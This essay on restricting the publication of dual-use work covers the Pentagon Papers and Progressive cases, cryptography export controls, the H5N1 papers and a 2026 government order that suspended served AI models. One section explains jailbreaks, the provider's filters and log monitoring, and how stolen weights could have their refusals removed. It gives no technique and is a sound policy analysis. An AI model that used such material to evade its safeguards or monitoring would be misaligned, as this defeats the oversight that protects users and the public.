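# Restricting the publication of dual-use AI capabilities, from research papers to cyber-capable models served online

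## What dual-use publication restrictions are, and what changes when the release is an online service

Technical work is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in, and a paper on how a virus passes between animals can guide a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Governments, research funders, journals and companies have sometimes withheld such work, cut parts out of it or limited who could have it.

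For most of that history, the restrictions applied to documents, datasets and code, which exist in copies. Once a magazine has mailed an issue, nobody can recall it. Many of today's AI models run only on their provider's computers, and the provider can switch one off for every user within hours. Anthropic received a US government order concerning two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report timed at 10:29 that evening, described both as already offline. A provider can also restore access. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

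*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies the term "dual-use" to AI as a whole, because AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them can serve civilian or military purposes, and good or bad ones. That definition covers almost everything in the field, so a workable restriction needs a narrower target. In 2026 the target has often been the cyber-capable model, one that can find software flaws or write working attacks at a level that matters to security.

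### The instruments, and five questions to ask of them

Publication restrictions differ mainly in who imposes them and in the penalty for ignoring them. Secrecy laws are the most severe, because they make it a crime to disclose certain information. The US law on nuclear weapons applies even to people who worked the information out for themselves. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, program or technology to a foreign place or person, so the control depends on the recipient as well as the content. Conditions on research funding are milder. An agency that pays for an experiment can require a review before the results are published, but a scientist who breaks the condition risks losing a grant rather than going to prison, and the condition doesn't bind scientists funded by other sources.

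Voluntary review means an author shows the work to officials or outside experts and then decides whether to follow their advice. In practice, the author may not be entirely free to refuse. In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine reluctantly changed the text and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. Journals can also redact a paper by printing a finding without the method behind it, though one journal's redaction does not bind other journals. Finally, a developer can withhold its own work without outside approval, and outsiders usually cannot overturn that decision.

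Authors who restrict a publication rarely withhold all of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the choice into content (what the author releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They also observe that few AI laboratories ever published everything, and that many papers came without the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for commercial or practical reasons. Brundage and colleagues had already suggested risk assessment before publication and "central access licensing". Such licensing is close to what is now called structured access, which lets people use a capability under conditions without giving them a copy of it.

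Whether restriction is worthwhile depends on some factual disagreements, which Whittlestone and Ovadya set out. Sceptics expect that another group will soon build and release the same thing, so holding back achieves little. Supporters answer that even a delay can give defenders time to prepare, as in computer security, where researchers commonly warn a software maker before they announce a flaw. Restriction can also concentrate control of a technology in a few wealthy laboratories and countries. Whittlestone and Ovadya think good procedures would reduce this danger, partly by making it harder for a laboratory to cite misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

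That puts a good deal of weight on procedure, so it helps to ask the same things of every case:

- Who decides? It may be an official, a judge, an editor, a funder or the developer, and some of these have a stake in the answer.
- By what criteria? An author can plan around a written test, but not around a judgement that somebody forms on the day.
- On what evidence, and does the restricted party get to see it?
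- How fast? This covers both how soon the restriction starts and how long it runs before anyone else checks it.
- With what appeal? An appeal route is any procedure by which a restricted author, company or user can get someone else to reconsider the decision. A second letter to the same official is not one.

### Prior restraint: the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

American courts have examined prior restraints more closely than any other kind of restriction. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. Judges presume that such an order violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press.

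The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Two newspapers had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them from printing it. The justices ruled on 30 June, four days after hearing argument. In a short joint opinion, they repeated that a prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and found that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying one.

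It is less clear what would have met that burden, because the six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the press. Douglas added that no statute barred the newspapers from publishing, that numerous sets of the papers were already in circulation, and that nothing in the disputed material was more recent than 1968. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the disclosure must threaten direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation or its people, a phrase that later became a test.

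Eight years later a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, tried that test with an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The freelance writer Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from interviews, visits to weapons plants and published sources, hoping to show that secrecy about the bomb served no purpose. On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received the manuscript from the magazine's managing editor, who asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the text were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and by 9 March the government had a temporary court order against publication.

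In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren of the United States District Court, W. D. Wisconsin, explained that the Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as someone thinks of it, even if nobody has marked it. The Act forbids anyone to disclose it if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government seek an injunction.

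Warren granted one on 26 March. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds: they were history, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a weapon sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"). He based his decision on a "disparity of risk": a later court could correct his mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to thermonuclear war.

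The argument is appealing but has two weaknesses. Helping another country build a weapon sooner is a serious harm, but it is hard to call it immediate. And if the feared outcome is bad enough, the disparity favours the censor however unlikely the outcome is. Such a criterion requires good evidence about likelihood, and in this case all the evidence was in written statements. Bethe, whose article officials had cut in 1950, swore for the government that the concepts were not in the public literature. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer, disputed the government's case. Warren did not have the experts cross-examined, and he declined to appoint a neutral panel because he thought it would only add opinions. The most important statements were classified. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could publish, so their lawyers could read the classified evidence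 but not discuss it with them.

The defendants then tried to show that the information was already public. A researcher had found two government reports on an open library shelf at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three of the concepts at issue. Warren kept the injunction in force in June, in a second opinion from the United States District Court, W. D. Wisconsin, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain, though he admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He also held that newspaper and magazine articles touching on the concepts had not made them public, because those articles were vague and speculative while Morland's was precise.

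Other people's publications ended the case. Physicists wrote to one senator about what was already public, and a hobbyist named Charles Hansen wrote to another with a design he had worked out himself. The Department of Energy classified the physicists' letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter. The government dropped the case, the appeals court cancelled the injunction, and Morland's article came out in November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right, so his decision is a weak precedent. Still, his "preliminary" order kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months. The lawsuit may even have spread the secret, because the government's effort to block the article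 showed readers that Morland's design was essentially correct.

### The Freedman safeguards

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court objected to the delays in a film censorship scheme. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. To challenge the law, a Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state conceded that the board would have approved the film. The justices threw out the conviction because of the board's procedure. The board had no deadline, and if it refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and the ban stood until he won. In the only reported case that gave a timetable, the first judicial ruling took four months and final victory took six. Few exhibitors would go through that for one film, so the board's decision could be final in practice, even though Maryland's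 highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

The Court did not forbid advance review of films. It required three safeguards:

1. The censor bears the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
2. The censor must, within a short fixed period, either issue the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and only briefly.
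3. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a judge.

The US Supreme Court has demanded fast court review of censorship. As a workable model, it pointed to a New York law on obscene books under which a hearing could follow within a day and a decision within two days after that. In 1968 it struck down an Illinois film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the censor had to go to court.

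In *The Progressive*, the government went to court itself nine days after it received the manuscript, and it accepted the burden of proof, but the courts never reached a prompt final decision. Harris (2007), in *The First Amendment and the End of the World*, later proposed a scheme similar to Freedman's for catastrophically dangerous information. It would restrict only the most dangerous kinds, require a warrant before the government seizes anything, and have a court review the seizure quickly afterwards.

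All of this law concerns expression, which in these cases was a text or a film. Whether a court would extend the same protection to an AI model that answers questions online is a separate question. The three safeguards are still useful for judging any restriction, because they address appeals that come too late to help, a problem that can arise in any medium.

### What a served model is, and what its provider can do

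A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker. When a model is served online, the provider keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests to those computers over the internet. Software may check each request for signs of misuse before the model processes it, and may check the answer before the user receives it. The provider can also log the exchange. The model's safeguards consist of these checks, the monitoring of logs, and the refusals the model has learned.

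The provider of an online service has powers that the publisher of a document lacks. It can revoke access from one customer or all of them. It can also tell users apart, at least by account, and so give a security firm abilities that it denies to the public. If *The Progressive* had mailed its full article to trusted physicists and a shortened one to everyone else, it could not have expected the full version to stay among the physicists.

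A provider can also search its logs for actual attempts at misuse, whereas Warren had to guess how a foreign weapons programme might use an article. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 for this reason, and lost some goodwill among customers by doing so. Such logs could be much better evidence than competing affidavits. But they belong to the provider, and an official or judge who wants to rely on them needs some way to see them, as does a customer who has lost access.

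The provider can also change a served model after a review, which isn't possible with a printed article. A reviewer who finds a fault can therefore ask for a repair instead of a ban, and the provider may be able to add a new filter within a week. An approval can become outdated just as quickly, because the provider may have changed the model since the review.

These powers complicate the older tests. Warren's disparity of risk depended on publication being final. A mistaken release of a served model is partly reversible, which weakens the case for stopping it in advance and strengthens the case for monitoring it closely afterwards. Freedman's second safeguard is hard to apply to a model already in wide use, because switching the model off disrupts the status quo, whereas briefly delaying an unshown film preserves it. Nor can a stranger end the dispute as Hansen did, since nobody else has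 the weights to publish. The nearest equivalent would be a competitor's model with the same abilities, but showing that the abilities match would take testing, whereas Warren could compare two texts side by side.

### What a provider cannot easily do

A restriction on some users can shut down an online service for everyone if the provider has no quick way to sort its users. Providers can tell accounts apart much more easily than they can identify the people behind them. A provider may see an email address, a payment card and the rough location of a connection, but none of these establishes citizenship. A French engineer working in Ohio looks much like an American colleague, and a connection that appears to come from Ohio may begin somewhere else. This mattered in June 2026. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive required a block on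 foreign nationals, not a general shutdown. The block included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and the company argued that it had no choice but to disable the models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Intent is even harder to detect. A request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from its maintainer or someone planning to attack it, unless the provider knows something about who is asking.

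A provider also cannot guarantee that its safeguards will hold. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which give access to a wide range of forbidden abilities. Internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and it suspected that no provider could achieve perfect resistance. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to use monitoring to catch those that worked. Anthropic wrote this while contesting a government order, so it had every reason to argue against a standard of perfection. But if it is right, a rule that allows release only when no jailbreak exists would block every release,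 and a usable criterion has to account for how much a jailbreak unlocks and how much harm could follow.

Switching a model off does not take back the answers it has already given, so a user who obtained working attack code still has it. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the model itself becomes as hard to recall as a printed magazine, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can remove its refusals and run it without the provider's filters and logs.

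## Cryptography papers and code, 1977 to 2000

American officials tried most of these instruments on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, within about twenty years. The field is dual-use, since a cipher that protects a bank's transfers protects a foreign ministry's telegrams just as well. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an interest on both sides because its job is to read other governments' communications and to protect those of the United States.

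For decades the military had a near monopoly on cryptography. University researchers began publishing on it in the 1970s, and Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the government's worries. Foreign governments might learn from the papers that their own codes were weak, adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or discover principles behind American equipment, some of which stayed in service for decades. But American companies increasingly needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

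### A warning letter about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about its publications on encryption. The IEEE had scheduled a symposium with several papers on new methods, including work by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford on public-key cryptography, which can let two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Meyer warned that the speakers and the IEEE might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which treats cryptography with defence uses as a munition and requires a licence to export it.

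The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from the universities, and the government took no action. A Senate committee concluded in April 1978 that Meyer had written on his own initiative, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Even so, researchers could not easily dismiss the threat, because the export rules were too vague to show whether they covered a conference talk. In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers told the President's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department never published this opinion, and cryptographers did not see it until a House subcommittee published it in February 1980.

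### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government applied a different law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. He had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, and the foundation that held his patent rights applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order that forbade him to disclose the principles of the device to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

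Davida could not easily have complied. Several students in his office overheard the telephone call in which he first learned of the order. He had to report the names of people who had received his technical report, but his department's secretary may already have sent it to anyone who asked. He also worried about having to prove that he had not leaked it himself. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and on 15 June a one-paragraph document cancelled the order.

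Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle-level employee had requested it although the material was already in the open literature. At about the same time the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two other Seattle inventors, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Inman took responsibility for that order. His reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought it right to "err on the side of national security". The Patent and Trademark Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, again after public protest. Inman then required a board of senior NSA staff to agree before the agency requested another order.

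According to the House committee, patent examiners compared applications with lists of sensitive technologies and showed likely matches to defence agencies. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Two hundred of those orders covered applications that arrived with security markings, which usually meant that they came from the government or a contractor.

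An invention qualifies for a secrecy order if an agency head believes its disclosure would be detrimental to national security. The patent office may point out that the invention is already public, but if the agency insists, the office must issue the order and withhold the patent. The office also considered inventors still bound by an order after they abandoned their applications. An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it. Orders did not need yearly renewal during a national emergency, and because President Truman's emergency of 1950 formally remained in effect, some continued without review until March 1979.

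An inventor who objects to an order must first petition the Commissioner of Patents and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office's records showed only three appeals to the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled. Up to 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Appeals are difficult because the test, as worded, depends on an agency head's opinion, and an inventor can do little to prove that an order fails it.

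The Act also lets an inventor seek compensation from the agency that asked for the order, once the patent office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent. If the agency offers too little, the inventor can sue. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten of them. The largest settlements went to companies such as International Telephone and Telegraph, and covered the government's use of the invention as well as the secrecy. A private inventor has trouble proving what an invention is worth, because its value depends on what buyers would pay and the order stops the inventor from describing it to them. FA Magazine's *Congratulations Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* called one later payment to private inventors a rare instance in the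 law's 65-year history.

The Act is still in force, with the same test. A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025) repeated that the Commissioner "must issue" an order once an agency head decides that disclosure would be harmful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counted 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The NSA sponsored only two of the 674 new orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 orders for fiscal 2025, with 18 new ones against private inventors. As the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out, the agencies have not released the detailed criteria they use, so outsiders cannot judge whether the orders are sensible.

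### Voluntary review by the NSA

The Invention Secrecy Act restrained researchers who disclosed their work to the government in a patent application, but it did not cover those who simply published. Inman said the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen if Davida had sent his work to a journal instead of seeking a patent.

Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography. In a speech in January 1979, he suggested a new law that would cover only a central core of critical information. Under it, the government would have to bear the burden of proof, get a judge's approval, perhaps in a special court, and promptly compensate people who lost money. These conditions are close to the safeguards the Supreme Court had demanded of Maryland's film censors. Congress did not pass such a law, so the NSA had to rely on persuasion and, for a time, research funding.

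In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his proposed research, because the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused NSA money. He feared that the agency might later classify his work, cut off his funds if he objected, and leave him without due process. The foundation approved his grant in December on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and postpone publishing them for up to sixty days while officials checked. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same condition for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

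Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected making every author submit cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

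*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented the group's proposal in a computing journal. As Wallerstein described it, the NSA would consult the technical societies about which research areas to cover and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers would not have to take part, or to comply if they did.

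Davida was the group's only dissenter. He opposed any restraint because he saw no reliable way to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. He also feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. That was a light burden, but two friendly settlements are little evidence of how the five-member committee would have treated a serious disagreement. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" result might be published before anyone could stop it, because journals considered the papers while the agency was reviewing them.

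Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject as well as anyone and rarely found a problem. Its reviews were quick and placed little burden on authors, but in most sciences the government could not have offered such a review. A wider review by the National Academy of Sciences in the same year concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

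### A book and a disk with the same code

Davida told Congress in 1980 that theory and application often differ very little in computer science, because someone with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encrypting machine almost overnight. By the 1990s anyone with a personal computer could do the same, and the dispute over publication shifted from papers to programs.

Programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program, in a language such as C. Widely available tools called compilers translate it into instructions that a computer can run. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained printed source code for several encryption programs. Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export the book, and later whether he could export a disk with its code.

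Karn filed a commodity jurisdiction request, which exporters use to ask whether an item belongs on the State Department's list of munitions. Within three weeks, on 2 March 1994, the department answered that the book was not subject to the munitions rules. A week later Karn submitted the disk. The department decided that the disk was a "defense article", in the same category as military cipher equipment, so he would need a licence to send it abroad.

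Karn appealed twice within the department. He first appealed on 10 June 1994 to a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, who rejected the appeal on 7 October. His second appeal, made to an Assistant Secretary on 5 December, failed on 13 June 1995. By then, fifteen months had passed since he submitted the disk, and everyone who had considered it worked for the department that had classified it. He sued that September.

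Judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled against Karn on every point. Karn's most practical argument was that the department had acted arbitrarily by treating identical code differently. Courts can normally set aside arbitrary agency decisions, but under the Arms Export Control Act the designation of a defence article "shall not be subject to judicial review". Karn replied that this provision protected only the general list, and that a court could still decide whether a particular disk was on it. Richey thought that reading strained, and wrote that accepting it would let every disappointed exporter go to court.

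The statute could not bar constitutional claims, so Richey considered those. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code. Officials had restricted the disk because it could help foreign targets hide their communications, not because they objected to any idea in the code. Richey therefore applied a lenient test that the Supreme Court had used for a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a restriction passes if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

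Karn offered evidence that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or over the internet, and argued that controlling the disk protected nothing. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it, so the government won without having to show that exporting the disk would do any additional damage. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren had at least considered whether the information was already public.

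The remaining issue was the difference between printed code and code on disk. The U.S. Department of State's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* argued that a few more steps would make the code on the disk part of a working encryption program. Karn thought the difference was trivial because a reader could type or scan the printed code, but he conceded that this took more time and effort. Richey considered that concession enough to make the distinction rational.

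Printed source code took more work to use than code on a disk, but organised volunteers could do that work. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books and exported them lawfully. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. It still makes sense for a regulator to consider how much work a user must do. An AI model served online takes less work to use than Karn's disk did, because the user has nothing to compile.

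### Whether code is speech

Daniel Bernstein got a different answer in California. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with the source code. The State Department first told him he needed a licence for all of it. After he sued in 1995, officials said their decision covered only the code.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In April 1996, less than a month after Richey's decision, she held that source code is speech. In December she found the State Department's licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules that same month, so the parties argued the point again. In August 1997 Patel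 struck down the new rules as they applied to encryption software, because the government had singled it out for worse treatment than other software. Most programs were free of export control once published, but encryption programs remained subject to it.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two to one in May 1999. The majority observed that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It then compared the licensing system with the Freedman safeguards. Commerce officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal. The dissenting judge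 thought that encryption source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, and that people exported it for what it did.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the majority's opinion, so nobody could rely on it as precedent. That opinion is the most detailed application of the Freedman safeguards to software by an American appeals court. The government relaxed the rules before the larger panel could decide, and the case went back to Patel's court, which eventually dismissed it.

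Peter Junger's case did leave a precedent. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. A district judge upheld the rules in 1998, reasoning that source code was mainly functional and only occasionally expressive, and that exporting it was not speech.

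The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed him in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They also held that the government may regulate what code does, under the same lenient test that Richey had used, but they applied the test more closely than he had. The government would have to show that the harm it feared was real, not conjectural, and the evidence so far did not settle the matter. Because the rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back for reconsideration without deciding whether the restriction was valid.

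*Junger* therefore allows people who write source code to challenge restrictions on publishing it under the First Amendment, but does not guarantee that they will win. The decision concerned code that people write and read. The court did not consider a service that runs a program for customers without showing them the code.

### From licences to notices

President Clinton began the transfer to Commerce with an executive order signed on 15 November 1996, and new rules took effect on 30 December. Ordinary commercial encryption was no longer a munition, but exporters still needed a licence for much of it. The order justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, the same theory on which Karn had lost. It also said that exports could do harm even if comparable products were already available abroad, and that arguing the question of foreign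 availability in court would expose secrets.

The rules still treated paper and disk differently. They covered source code on a disk but not in print, though the department reserved the option of controlling print that a machine could scan. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. Model providers face a later version of this problem when they try to distinguish domestic users from foreign ones.

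The move helped Karn's case a little. In January 1997 an appeals court sent it back to the district court because the munitions law's ban on judicial review might no longer apply. The benefit to companies was less obvious. In the U.S. Congress' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), a witness from the wireless company Qualcomm described an application that had been pending at State for 42 days when the new rules arrived. State returned it undecided, and Commerce took another 42 days to approve it, though he conceded that the paperwork was somewhat lighter.

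By the end of the decade businesses needed strong encryption for electronic commerce, and the controls were costing American companies foreign sales. The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on 14 January 2000. The new rule let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. It still banned exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

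Published source code did not even need the technical review. An author could post it for anyone to download by e-mailing the department a copy or the internet address no later than the time of posting. The code had to be publicly available, and its author could not demand a royalty on products that others developed from it. Authors still could not knowingly send the code to any of the seven countries, but posting it on an open website did not count as knowingly doing so. The e-mail only notified officials, who had no application to refuse or delay, so authors no longer needed an appeal.

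The policy stayed in place after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. In 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring e-mail notification for most published encryption code and kept the requirement only for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

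## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2015

By 2012 an American could post encryption code online after e-mailing the government. That spring, however, the Dutch government told a virologist in Rotterdam that he needed an export licence to send a paper on the H5N1 bird flu virus to an American journal. Experts had already spent months arguing over whether to publish the paper in full. They left an unusually detailed record of the debate, including the reasons of the reviewers who were outvoted.

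H5N1 was devastating bird populations. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably through direct contact with birds, but it did not spread from person to person. Scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that the virus could become transmissible through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, so the dispute was about publishing the methods and data.

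### Advice to leave out the methods

The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the NIH, which in October asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, as Enemark recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (2017). The NSABB is an expert committee that advises the US government on biological research others could misuse. In 2005 it had agreed that journals should publish two papers on the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 50 million people.

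The board could read a manuscript, question its authors and make recommendations, but it had no legal power to stop publication or order changes. Its advice went to the NIH director and the health secretary, according to a press statement from the NSABB (2012). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) points out that American law did not prevent authors from posting such work online themselves.

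In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without some of the details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) later explained that the board thought health officials needed to know H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had been unsure of before the papers. But the board also concluded that the specific findings would enable others to make such a virus, and it hoped that leaving out details would prevent this while still warning officials.

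The board's chair, Paul Keim, said it did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give certain authorised researchers the full account.

No system existed for sharing the redacted details only with qualified scientists and health officials, so redaction would have withheld them from a flu researcher in Vietnam as well as from a terrorist. Someone would have had to decide who around the world qualified, send them the text and keep it from spreading further. The NSABB noted that many of the unsolved questions were legal. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that full publication was the journal's default position because no such system existed. Daniel Patrone and colleagues surveyed 127 journal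 editors in 27 countries and predicted that editors would be reluctant to withhold a paper without a practical way to identify responsible researchers and get the information to them.

### The reversal in March 2012

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, and its participants recommended full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there, clarified several points and then revised their manuscripts. The US health department asked the NSABB to look at the new versions.

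The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors, received a classified briefing, and heard from public health officials, flu specialists, journal editors and security experts. The board favoured unrestricted communication of research unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or the information was so dangerous that no benefit could justify the risk.

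The members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority no longer thought that the papers would enable misuse in the near term. As they read the data, neither paper described a virus that was both very likely to cause serious disease and able to spread through the air between ferrets. If the authors added information on how to make one, the board would have to reconsider. The majority also saw more benefit than in December, because health officials might use the findings to watch for dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile.

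They were also worried about relations with other countries. The NIH director, Francis Collins, told the board that redaction might jeopardise a 2011 agreement on sharing flu virus samples, Enemark reports. Developing countries had supplied the H5N1 samples and expected to benefit from wealthier countries' research on them.

The six dissenters disagreed mainly about the facts. They thought that Fouchier's modified viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, so the paper could enable misuse soon. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits. Mutations selected in a laboratory may differ from those that arise in nature, so looking for them could distract health officials from more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was unlikely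 to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Keim had earlier said much the same about surveillance.

None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, which supported the majority's view. But virologists disagreed about how contagious and harmful the virus would be in humans.

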